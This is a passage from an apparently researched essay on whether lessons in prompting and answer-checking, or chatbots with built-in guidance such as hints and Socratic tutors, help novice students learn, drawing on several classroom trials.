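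Many of the weakest students may have been missing from the analysis as well. Of the 1,024 students assigned to a lesson, only 431 were included. Some had left the course in its first weeks, and others had declined to take part or had not finished the first survey. Another 103 did the lesson but not the last test, which was an optional question at the end of the final exam. Students who found the exam hard were probably less likely to have time for it. Those 103 had started with similar prompting scores to the students who stayed, but those scores don't show whether they were equally good at programming. Similar numbers dropped out of all four groups, so the comparison between lessons is still fair, but the loss is much more likely to distort findings about which students benefit.

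Even with better data on ability, the analysis would answer only part of the question. It compared gains in prompting, and two students who improved equally at writing prompts could still differ greatly in how much programming they learned from using them. It also compared the longer lessons with a reminder rather than with no guidance, and it could easily have missed real differences. The one possible difference it found was that women and non-binary students gained more than men from the writing exercise, relative to the reminder, by an estimated 17 percentage points (plus or minus about 15). That result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

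The Texas experiment by Anand and Idan did test prior knowledge, along with participants' skill at prompting a chatbot and checking its replies. Novices who were good at this gained more from ChatGPT than participants who already knew the subject, while novices who were bad at it gained much less. This doesn't show that a prompting lesson would help Tom, because nobody taught these participants to prompt, and the skilled novices may have differed in other ways. Someone who is good with chatbots may also have a head start in studying language models that they would not have in mechanics. The paper also describes the measure of skill inconsistently, as a self-rating in one place and as observed performance in another.

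None of these experiments combines a prompting lesson, random assignment and a large group of students tested on their knowledge of the subject. The robotics study in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes* comes closest. It tested students beforehand and checked whether guidance on prompts helped those with low scores more or less than the rest. It found no difference, but each comparison included fewer than 60 students, all in a graduate course. The guidance also came from the software they were typing into, not from a lesson they had to remember.

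### Naming what you do not understand

Before any lesson, students in the Toronto trial earned between 54% and 59% of the available marks for naming the difficulty, far more than for most other parts of a prompt. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this part needs little teaching. That may be true of what they measured, but a prompt got full marks for this part if it correctly stated the type of problem, such as wrong output or an unknown piece of syntax. Tom's line about wrong output would have scored as well as Mara's question about the last number, though only Mara has found where the problem is.

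The first two tests also made the task easier than it is in real life. Students saw a fictional classmate's assignment, her code and its output, and wrote a prompt on her behalf, so they did not have to notice their own confusion. The last test came closer to requiring this. It asked them to write a prompt that would help them learn about foreign keys, which link one table in a database to another. The course had not covered databases, so most students were probably new to the topic. The writing group's gain in naming the difficulty fell from 33 points right after the lesson to 7 points on this test, and the other groups' gains were 2 points or less. None of the gains on the last test was clearly different from zero.

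This is only one question, and it involved no faulty code for students to describe, so the researchers caution against comparing it directly with the earlier tests. Forgetting could also explain the drop. But students still did better than in the first week at stating their level and asking for a teaching method. A student can learn to do those things once and apply them to any subject, but has to work out what they find difficult each time, and the lesson may not help much with that when the topic is new.

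The lesson was not designed to teach this skill. Xiao and colleagues based it on a five-stage model of help-seeking, which begins with realising that one needs help and ends with reacting to the help received. They focused on the middle stages, where a student recognises that a chatbot can be a tutor and words the request. They left out the earlier stages because those are the same whether a student turns to a chatbot or a person. This is a reasonable way to keep a lesson short, but novices are likely to have the most trouble with one of the stages it omits.

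Two small studies describe the trouble students have with prompting. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, medical students said they learned to write better prompts with practice. Those who knew more biochemistry wrote more precise prompts and could correct errors, while weaker students struggled to direct the chatbot. In *How should we teach chatbot interaction to students*, Klar (2024) watched eight German school students use a chatbot, without instruction, to research topics of their choice. They asked 44 direct questions but only one follow-up question. One student who wanted a research question asked for a "simple" one, then a "short" one, then a "good" one, without managing to say what was wrong with the suggestions. Klar argues that knowing how to write an elaborate prompt is less useful to students who don't know what to do next.

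A novice can sometimes get around this by showing the chatbot their work. Tom's program contains his mistake, so a chatbot can find it even if his description is vague, and the guiding questions he asked for can lead him to it. This works less well for the physics problem, where he has written nothing down. He could instead ask the chatbot to test him on the earlier chapters until it finds something he cannot do. Four of Klar's eight students made a similar but simpler request when they asked the chatbot what they could ask about their topic. A prompting lesson could teach novices to ask for help finding the gap in their understanding before it teaches them to describe one.

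## Teaching students how to check answers

A student who has asked a good question still has to decide whether to believe the reply. Some lessons teach this with a short text about how chatbots work and where they fail, while others have students practise finding faults in real replies. In a small trial in Estonia, reading such a text mainly made students reject more answers, including right ones. Lessons with practice have changed students' behaviour in more useful ways, but the studies of them had weaker designs. None of this research tested what students had learned once they no longer had the chatbot.

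### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a full introduction to ChatGPT or only its opening part, which described what ChatGPT does well. The full version also explained how ChatGPT produces text, showed screenshots of real mistakes and gave advice on using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full version and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

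Everyone then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or picked their own from four options.

Reading the full text did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Students who had read it accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance with so few students. But reading it nearly doubled under-reliance. Those students rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1% in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference.

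One of the puzzles was about two clocks. Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is really 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is really 5 minutes fast. When Tiit thinks it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, so the real time is 12:15. Leo's clock shows 12:20, and he adds 10 minutes to get 12:30. ChatGPT made a mistake in the first step of its solution, where it put Tiit's clock at 11:55.

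Half of the 36 students accepted that solution. Another 17 rejected it but chose a different wrong answer, and one student got it right. Across all four puzzles with wrong solutions, students who rejected ChatGPT's answer chose the correct one 32% of the time. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so many of these rejections were probably hunches rather than successful checks.

The study may overstate how often students thought a right answer was wrong. Students could only solve a puzzle themselves if they first refused ChatGPT's answer, so some may have refused a right answer because they wanted to try the puzzle.

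### Caution and discernment

A student who rejects every chatbot answer avoids the wrong ones only by rejecting the right ones too. To tell whether a lesson has improved students' judgement, researchers therefore have to look at how students treat both right and wrong answers. With signal detection theory, they can measure how well students distinguish the two separately from how willing students are to accept answers in general.

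The usual measure of how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones is d′ ("d-prime"). Researchers calculate it from the percentage of right answers the person accepts and the percentage of wrong answers they accept. They convert each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then they subtract the position for wrong answers from the position for right answers. Someone who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2, and someone who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0.

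The students who read the full text accepted 63.2% of right answers (z = 0.34) and 48.7% of wrong ones (z = −0.03), so their d′ is about 0.37.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 0.37 |

This is a rough calculation from group averages, and Puppart and Aru did not report d′. Each student judged only four answers of each kind. The right and wrong answers also belonged to different puzzles, some of which may have been harder. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, so it does not show that the text harmed students' judgement. Students did become warier, but there is no sign that the text made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

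Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general distrust of ChatGPT, because distrust should also have led students to accept fewer wrong answers. Students did accept fewer, by about 7 percentage points, but the trial was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance. The time students took also fits with general caution, since those who spent longer on answers accepted fewer of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The full text did not slow students down, as both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each answer.

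People can do much better than this. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking mechanics or electromagnetism. The students judged four solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. They accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 by the same rough method.

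Knowing the subject probably helped, but the two studies also asked different questions. Deutsch and Oca asked whether each solution was correct, while Puppart and Aru asked students whether they wanted to use it. The Estonian students also knew the necessary mathematics, since the puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Some of them may have been able to check the answers but not thought to do so. A reminder to check might be enough for them, but it would help Tom less because he would not know how.

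### A workshop with practice

Clerc and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how chatbots produce text and why a fluent reply can be wrong, and the class discussed common faults in replies. Small groups then received a goal and a first prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the practice tasks resembled the later science problems.

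Two days after the workshop, 116 pupils each worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 were from classes that had not. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, and three of each pupil's six prompts left out important information. For Tom's ball, an incomplete prompt might ask how long a ball thrown up at 20 metres per second takes to land, without mentioning the roof. The chatbot would correctly answer that question with 4 seconds, but this would be the wrong answer to the homework problem.

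| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score with the chatbot, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The Estonian text had reduced acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. Here, workshop pupils accepted incomplete prompts 15 percentage points less often than other pupils did, but complete prompts only 5 points less often. This could mean that the workshop helped pupils tell the two apart, but the evidence is weak. Clerc and colleagues measured this ability with d′ and got 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the workshop made pupils more likely to act when they noticed that a prompt was incomplete, but not much better at noticing. The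 large difference in follow-up questions fits that explanation.

Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's replies were correct. The judgements of pupils who took the workshop depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which suggests that they checked more accurately. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they could not compare these judgements with the replies.

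When pupils who had not attended the workshop replaced a complete prompt with one of their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted the prompt. Workshop pupils did not lose marks in this way. Telling pupils to question everything could therefore lower their marks if they don't know what a good prompt has to contain.

The difference in scores is harder to interpret. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of science ability. The workshop classes may already have been slightly better at science, which could explain the 1.1-point gap. Pupils also had the chatbot throughout, so the scores measure how well they performed with its help.

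The researchers could not tell whether novices benefited, because they had no test of science knowledge to separate weaker pupils from stronger ones. They also excluded 19 pupils who had not finished all six problems, probably including some of the weakest. Another 27 attended the workshop but missed the problem session.

### Checking when it takes effort

Students who learn to check answers may not do so every time. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on an American summer course about AI. The students took a 2.5-hour lesson on why chatbots invent facts and sources and how to spot these inventions. Before and after the lesson, they answered questions about current events and collected ten links to support one side of a debate. They could use any tool, including chatbots that the researchers provided. Those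 chatbots lacked recent news, so they were likely to give a wrong answer to a question such as whether Beyoncé's latest tour had come to Chicago.

Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that chatbots can be inaccurate, yet eight did not check what a chatbot told them about the news. After the lesson, only one student handed in an unchecked chatbot answer. The lesson had less effect on whether students submitted sources that did not exist. The number who submitted at least one fell from seven to four, and three of those four had checked their news answers.

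The researchers suggest that effort explains much of the difference. Searching for a news fact takes about as long as asking a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. Feedback may also matter. An instructor went through the answers to the first set of news questions, so students discovered that a chatbot had misled them, and four said this was why they switched to a search engine. Nobody gave them similar feedback on their links.

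The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being caught out. Students also had only two news questions after the lesson and four before it, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes afterward. Most had taken a computing course, and all had chosen to spend part of their summer studying AI, so they may have been unusually willing to change their habits.

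A teacher could provide this kind of feedback by planting errors for students to find. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, presents the design of a programming tutor called AlgoGPT that does this in one of its modes. Students give instructions in plain language, and the tutor writes code with subtle mistakes or gaps for them to review. If all the code had errors, students could do well by doubting everything. The Estonian results suggest that such exercises should also include correct code, with feedback when students reject it.

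### Shorter and less confident replies

The wording of a chatbot's reply may affect whether students check it. In a study by Grace Li and colleagues, students checked plain answers to news questions in 3 of 16 cases. When the reply recommended checking, they checked in 3 of 4. These numbers are very small, and students may have treated the questions differently for other reasons.

In a 2026 experiment, Tiffany Li and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in a statistics chatbot, tested one chatbot that gave shorter replies and another that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not make them consult other resources more. Learners using the uncertain chatbot adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

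Signal detection theory suggests why constant uncertainty might have mixed effects. If every reply sounds doubtful, the doubt doesn't help a learner tell right replies from wrong ones. It can make them trust all replies less, so they may ignore good explanations along with bad ones. Tiffany Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers would be more useful to Tom than one that appeared on every answer.

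### Checks that need little subject knowledge

Tom doesn't know enough mechanics to judge a reply that way, but some checks mostly take careful reading. He can look for each number from the homework in the chatbot's working. If the 25 metres never appears, the solution has probably ignored the roof. The French pupils practised a similar check when they compared a prompt with its goal.

A student can also look for contradictions within the reply. Two of the wrong solutions in Puppart and Aru's study had obvious ones. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams. In another, four people were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, but the working gave one person's age as 6. More than half of the students accepted the answer in each case, although noticing these errors took almost no mathematics. Students may therefore gain a lot from learning to read the working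 before accepting the answer.

Students can often check a calculation more decisively, by putting the answer back into the problem. Tom's textbook might give the height of the ball after *t* seconds as 25 + 20*t* − 5*t*². After 4 seconds, the height is 25 + 80 − 80 = 25 metres, so the ball is level with the roof and has not landed. After 5 seconds, the height is 25 + 100 − 125 = 0 metres, so the ball has landed. Tom can do this arithmetic without being able to solve the equation, but he needs some subject knowledge to find the right equation and realise that a height of zero means the ground.

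To check a fact, a student can open the source and see whether it exists and supports the claim. Judging the source's quality is harder. After Grace Li's lesson, students submitted fewer links that didn't work, but their sources were no more relevant or credible, and the lesson had not tried to teach students to judge this. With a course textbook, students don't have to make this judgment because an instructor has already chosen the book. But having a textbook is not enough, since learners using the earlier statistics chatbot had one and still missed most of the chatbot's errors.

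Students might also check an answer by asking the chatbot the same question again. Before their survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice mechanics questions and had it answer each one 100 times. On some questions its answers were split between two or three options, so a student who asked several times would probably have seen that something was wrong. But on two questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so matching answers are weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

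Asking for a solution by a different method should be a better test, because a mistake in one method may not affect the other. Tom could ask the chatbot to split the flight into the time up, the time back to roof level and the time from the roof to the ground. If this gave 5 seconds and the equation gave 4, he would know that at least one was wrong. He might not know which, but he could ask his teacher a precise question.

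Tom could not use any of these checks to find out that a correct answer had missed the main point of a problem. The researchers also did not teach the checks to students whose knowledge of the subject they had tested, so it is uncertain how much the checks would help novices. The most promising checks involve comparing things Tom can see, such as the worksheet and the reply, and require little knowledge that he doesn't already have.

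### Checking as chatbots improve

Puppart and Aru took their wrong solutions from GPT-4o in 2024, and newer chatbots make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics. When errors are rare, a lesson that makes students reject more answers of every kind would mostly make them reject right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right. At the acceptance rates of the Estonian students who read the short text, a student would accept about 3 of the 5 wrong answers and reject 18 of the right ones. At the rates of those who read the full text, a student would still accept 2 or 3 of the wrong answers and would reject 35 of the right ones. This is only an illustration, because real students would probably trust a more reliable chatbot more.

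How rare errors are depends on the chatbot. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, when it should have declined to answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model did better on factual accuracy.

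A novice may be safer with a model that gets fewer answers right if it also gets fewer wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who could spot the wrong answers might prefer Claude because it got more right. Tom could not spot them, so he would be safer with a model that declines to answer more often. Even without knowing the subject, he can tell when a model has declined.

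Rates have fallen quickly at some companies. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, had a rate of 88%, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis changed its test in October, so these figures are only roughly comparable with newer ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the way developers and researchers usually test models. If a test rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, a model scores higher by guessing, as a student would in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking.

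The hallucination rate of 59% covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, on a test that uses difficult questions, so it does not mean that a chatbot gets 59% of homework wrong. Students probably have more reason to check obscure facts and references than routine exercises, which leading models rarely get wrong.

Chatbots can also make mistakes other than factual errors. *EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up with their own instructions. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's procedures and limits more often than they gave incorrect content. They also often overloaded learners, for example by asking several questions at once. A lesson on spotting false statements would not prepare students for these problems, although a student who knows what the teacher intended could notice that the chatbot has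 skipped a step.

A chatbot that makes no mistakes can still mislead students. For example, it would mislead Tom if he forgot to mention the roof. He could notice the omission by comparing his prompt with the worksheet, or the chatbot could ask him where the ball starts.

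## Building the guidance into the chatbot

An instructor can set up the chatbot to ask Tom where the ball starts, so Tom doesn't have to remember a lesson. The instructor can also add hints and instruct the chatbot not to give the solution. In the trial that started much of this argument, such limits removed most of the harm that plain GPT-4 did to students' exam marks, but the students did no better than classmates who had only books. A later, much smaller trial suggests that using a chatbot that replies with questions may also change how students use ordinary chatbots afterwards.

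### Instructions that students do not see

Whoever sets up a chatbot can give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with the student's messages but the student never sees. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of system prompt they had written for GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both prompts for one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0.

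The plain prompt contained the problem and told GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer usually got one. The other prompt told GPT-4 never to give the full solution, to ask for the student's work before helping, and to start with as little information as possible and add more if the student still struggled. For this prompt, teachers supplied the correct answer (2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0) and an opening question about the slopes of parallel lines for students who had made no progress. They also warned that a student might read the slope of the original line as 2, when it is 2/3, and described how to respond.

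For the ball problem, a teacher could note that students who answer 4 seconds have probably forgotten the roof. When Tom types 4, the chatbot could ask him how high the ball is after 4 seconds. Unlike general advice about prompting, such a note supplies the specific mechanics Tom lacks.

Teachers may not have to write every hint themselves. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which scores rose by 17% among people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among people given no help. Gains were somewhat smaller with help written by human tutors, but that difference could be due to chance.

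Other software, such as HelpCoach, prompts students to clarify their questions instead of limiting the chatbot's replies. Stricter versions give no answer until the student has written a better question.

### Two versions of GPT-4 in Turkish classrooms

Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classes, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had plain GPT-4, some had the version with hints, and the rest had only their books and notes. The researchers assigned whole classes to these groups. The school had already placed students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of the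 main analysis.

The table gives the average scores of students with books and the researchers' estimates for the other two groups, as percentages.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with plain GPT-4 scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than students with books, a statistically significant difference. Students with hints scored almost the same as students with books. The hints therefore improved scores by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with unguided access, but not compared with having no chatbot. Students with hints still had a higher opinion of their exam performance than students with books had of theirs, and students with plain GPT-4 did not notice that they had done worse.

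The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the solution they revealed. The version with hints had the correct solution in its prompt. When the researchers asked plain GPT-4 for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Newer models rarely fail on school mathematics, so the harm may not carry over to them if it came from wrong answers rather than from getting answers at all.

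Bastani and colleagues argue that students used plain GPT-4 as a crutch. Students who tried to follow its solutions should have caught slips in arithmetic more often than errors in reasoning, but both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that students copied the answers. Errors in reasoning on a practice problem also had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problem. The researchers' estimates for problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly also support their argument. On those problems, plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 36 points and the version with hints raised them by 34, but students with plain GPT-4 still scored about 6 points lower than students with hints on the matching exam problems. An accurate chatbot would therefore probably remove the difference in practice scores but not the one in exam scores. The exam estimate is rough, however, and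 students with plain GPT-4 did not score significantly lower on those exam problems than students with books.

The messages students sent also fit the crutch explanation. By the fourth session, students using plain GPT-4 most often opened by asking for the answer (36% of opening messages), while those using the hints version most often opened with their own attempt at it (24%). The hints version changed what students typed without any lesson in prompting, but they learned no more than students who used books.

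### Weaker students in the Turkish trial

During practice, plain GPT-4 helped weaker students more than stronger ones. It raised scores by about 18 points for students whose grades the year before were below the median, and by about 10 for those above it. On the exam, plain GPT-4 lowered the scores of both groups, by 4 and 7 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

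The version with hints raised practice scores by 38 points in the weaker half and 34 in the stronger half. Compared with books, exam marks were 1.4 points lower in the weaker half and 0.5 points higher in the stronger half. These figures are consistent with no change in the gap between the halves, but also with a true change of about 7 points in the stronger students' favour or 3 points in the weaker students' favour. Within each class, both versions made practice marks more equal, but neither had a clear effect on how equal exam marks were.

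Last year's grades are also an imperfect measure of who was a novice. A student with good grades may have missed the lessons on combinatorics, and one with poor grades may understand lines and slopes. All the students had just watched a teacher solve an example on the board, so few of them were starting with no knowledge of the topic.

### A Socratic tutor and a prompt-refinement tutor

The Turkish trial tested students only on the topic they had just practised. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) also looked at what students did after the limits were removed. The researchers worked with volunteers in a graduate course on mobile robotics at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They randomly assigned each student to one of two chatbots based on GPT-5, both of which could draw on the course's slides, exercises and solutions.

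One was a Socratic tutor, which answered students with open questions about their reasoning instead of direct solutions. The other, a prompt-refinement tutor, checked whether each prompt was clear and either showed the student's own thinking or asked about a concept. If the prompt fell short, the tutor explained why and suggested two better ones, and the student had to pick one or rewrite the original before getting an answer.

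Students used their tutor in three lab sessions, each with a test, 75 minutes of programming and another test. In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the programming tasks, but this difference was gone by the second session. Gains between the tests were similar in the first two sessions. In the third, among 66 students, the Socratic group's gain was 0.72 standard deviations larger.

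Most of that difference comes from where the groups started. The Socratic group began the third session 0.52 standard deviations behind and ended it about 0.20 ahead. A group that does badly on one test by chance will usually do better on the next, so some of the catching up might have happened without any help. The two tests also had different formats. On the first, students had to explain an algorithm and put its steps in order, while the second was mostly multiple choice. With about 33 students in each group, a lead of 0.20 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

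The students themselves preferred the prompt-refinement tutor, rating it higher for learning and for writing useful prompts, perhaps because it required less of them. In the third session, they pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. A novice might do this even more, since a ready-made prompt removes the need to work out what to ask. Tom, for example, could send a good question about the ball without knowing why it was good.

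### Habits that lasted after the limits were gone

In the third session, the two tutors' students wrote similar kinds of prompts. Their prompts differed later, during a three-week group project in which 52 of the students used the same chatbot without either form of tutoring. Brender and colleagues sorted these 52 students by the requests that stood out in their messages.

| Main use of the unrestricted chatbot | After the Socratic tutor | After the prompt-refinement tutor |
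|---|---|---|
| Getting code or solutions, with good prompts | 14 | 11 |
| Understanding, with good prompts | 13 | 4 |
| Fixing errors, with poor prompts | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 23 |

Of the students who had used the Socratic tutor, 45% now asked mainly to understand, compared with 17% of the others. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant. Project teams with more students who asked to understand also did better in an oral exam on the theory behind their project than teams with more students who asked for help with errors. Brender and colleagues did not find that the Socratic tutor itself led to higher marks, so their results link the tutor to understanding only through the way students prompted. Students who were keener to understand may have both asked such questions and done well in the exam.

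The numbers are small, and students chose whether to use the chatbot for the project. Team members may also have split the work, with one person fixing errors while another read up on theory. The trial had no group without a tutor, so the difference between 13 and 4 could be because the Socratic tutor encouraged students to ask for understanding or because the prompt-refinement tutor discouraged it.

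In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes*, an earlier study by the same group, 26 students had to build each prompt in a form. They first chose whether they wanted to understand, write or fix code, and then filled in blanks about the problem. Another 32 used ChatGPT freely. Clear prompts aimed at understanding were more common with the form, but the difference did not last into the next session, when everyone could type freely. Most students saw little point in the form and resisted changing their habits.

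If help with prompts has little lasting effect on students, the later difference is probably due more to the Socratic tutor than to any harm from the prompt-refinement tutor. The comparison is indirect because the form and the tutor worked differently, but it suggests that software can make students write better prompts while it forces them to, without teaching them to do so on their own. The Socratic tutor did not correct prompts. Students had to explain their thinking to it week after week, and some may have come to expect that kind of conversation.

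### Guiding the student and leaving the chatbot alone

If the benefit comes from the conversation, students might get it from an ordinary chatbot by following a few rules. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without a chatbot, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same chatbot after training, with weekly reminders. The rules were to ask for reasoning before answers, request hints one step at a time and verify the chatbot's responses.

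The trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, against 2.4 for those with free access. On a final exam without help two weeks after the course, students who used the chatbot in the guided way averaged 70%, and the other two groups averaged 56%. With only about 12 students in each group, this difference could be chance. The researchers had also moved four students between the two chatbot groups, so that students were grouped by whether their chatbot use fit the rules rather than by whether they had been trained. Students who stick to such rules may be more diligent in other ways, so the exam results cannot show that the training worked. Even after the regrouping, only 41% of the guided students' practice chats included requests for step-by-step hints.

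A larger trial in Chile gives better evidence that advice to students can help. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot from ten semesters of econometrics course materials. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of students received emails encouraging them to use it. They used it more but scored no higher. Before the final exam, a new random half received three emails on how to learn with it. The emails suggested working step by step, checking answers, and using ready-made prompts to generate practice questions and feedback. Students who received this advice scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it.

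All students had access to the chatbot throughout, so the second trial tested the effect of the advice, not of access. Reminders to study are unlikely to explain the higher marks, because the first set of emails included them too. The practice questions may account for much of the improvement. The advice also came just before a demanding exam and with prompts that students could use at once, which may be why it raised marks when the longer prompting lessons in Toronto did not. Using the chatbot more was evidently not enough to raise marks, even though it contained course material.

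The kind of advice seems to matter less than one might expect, at least with early chatbots. In *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds with 145 students in a database course. Their chatbot, based on GPT-3, had instructions never to give solutions or write database queries. They randomly assigned each student to see a list of tips, see examples of good conversations, practise writing an opening question, or solve the problem before asking for help.

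Overall, 28% of students pasted in the first assignment question word for word. Students who saw the tips or examples, or who had to try first, did so less often, while those who practised writing an opening question did so more often. Students who had to try first averaged 57% on the homework, compared with 61% for those who did not, and 56% compared with 55% on related questions in the final exam. Both differences could be due to chance. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues gave 356 adults online some school mathematics problems and a chatbot. Scores with the chatbot did not differ significantly by the kind of advice people received, or by whether the chatbot had a hidden prompt instructing it to teach. This study did not test people later without the chatbot.

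### Students who ignore the hints

Built-in limits work only if students stay with the chatbot that has them. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a research staff member made sure nobody opened another website. At home, Tom can paste the problem into a different chatbot.

Students can also get around a chatbot's limits without leaving it. In one conversation studied by Neagu and colleagues, the chatbot held back the solution for several turns, then gave it when the student demanded it. The researchers measured how often students went along with a chatbot's questions and hints in 9,490 conversations. Another language model scored each student message, and the researchers converted the averages to a scale from −1 (the student always sets the direction) to +1 (the student always follows the tutor's lead). The averages were 0.30 and 0.36 for two university chatbots instructed to guide students,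 and 0.76 for school pupils talking with human tutors. These groups differed in age and subject, so the human tutors may not account for the whole difference.

Students cooperated somewhat more with chatbots that gave more guidance, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.35 across the guided chatbots used by real students). Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring a hint can be sensible. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct explanation, and one who changes the subject may have found a better question. Their study measured whether students followed the chatbot's guidance, but not whether they learned more by following it.

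Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, tested whether the amount of help a chatbot gave was linked to learning. They took 14,637 replies from a university course on AI and rated how much of the work the chatbot did for the student. Their scale had five levels: giving no real help with the task, prompting the student to think, giving a hint, explaining an approach and giving a complete solution. Earlier marks and the kinds of messages students had sent explained 12 to 30% of the variation in marks on three exams taken without AI. Adding the average amount of help explained only another 1 or 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

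This result is weak evidence against Socratic tutors because almost none of the replies were Socratic. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant, and 95% of its replies explained an approach or solved the problem outright. Only 43 replies gave a hint. The study therefore mostly compares students who got more explanations with students who got more solutions, and it cannot show what would happen if a chatbot gave hints most of the time. Lee and colleagues found that 41% of students asked about a concept in their next message after an explanation, compared with 26% after a full solution. The explanations may have encouraged these questions, or students who wanted to understand may have asked for explanations in the first place.

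### Whether novices can answer the questions

A Socratic tutor might ask Mara what the ball's height is when it lands. She would say zero, put that into her equation and carry on. Tom might answer the same question by saying he doesn't know. If the chatbot then asks what he knows about motion under gravity, he still can't answer, and he has learned nothing that helps him solve the problem. Kalyuga's account of working memory predicts this difficulty, because an open question leaves a novice searching for the next step.

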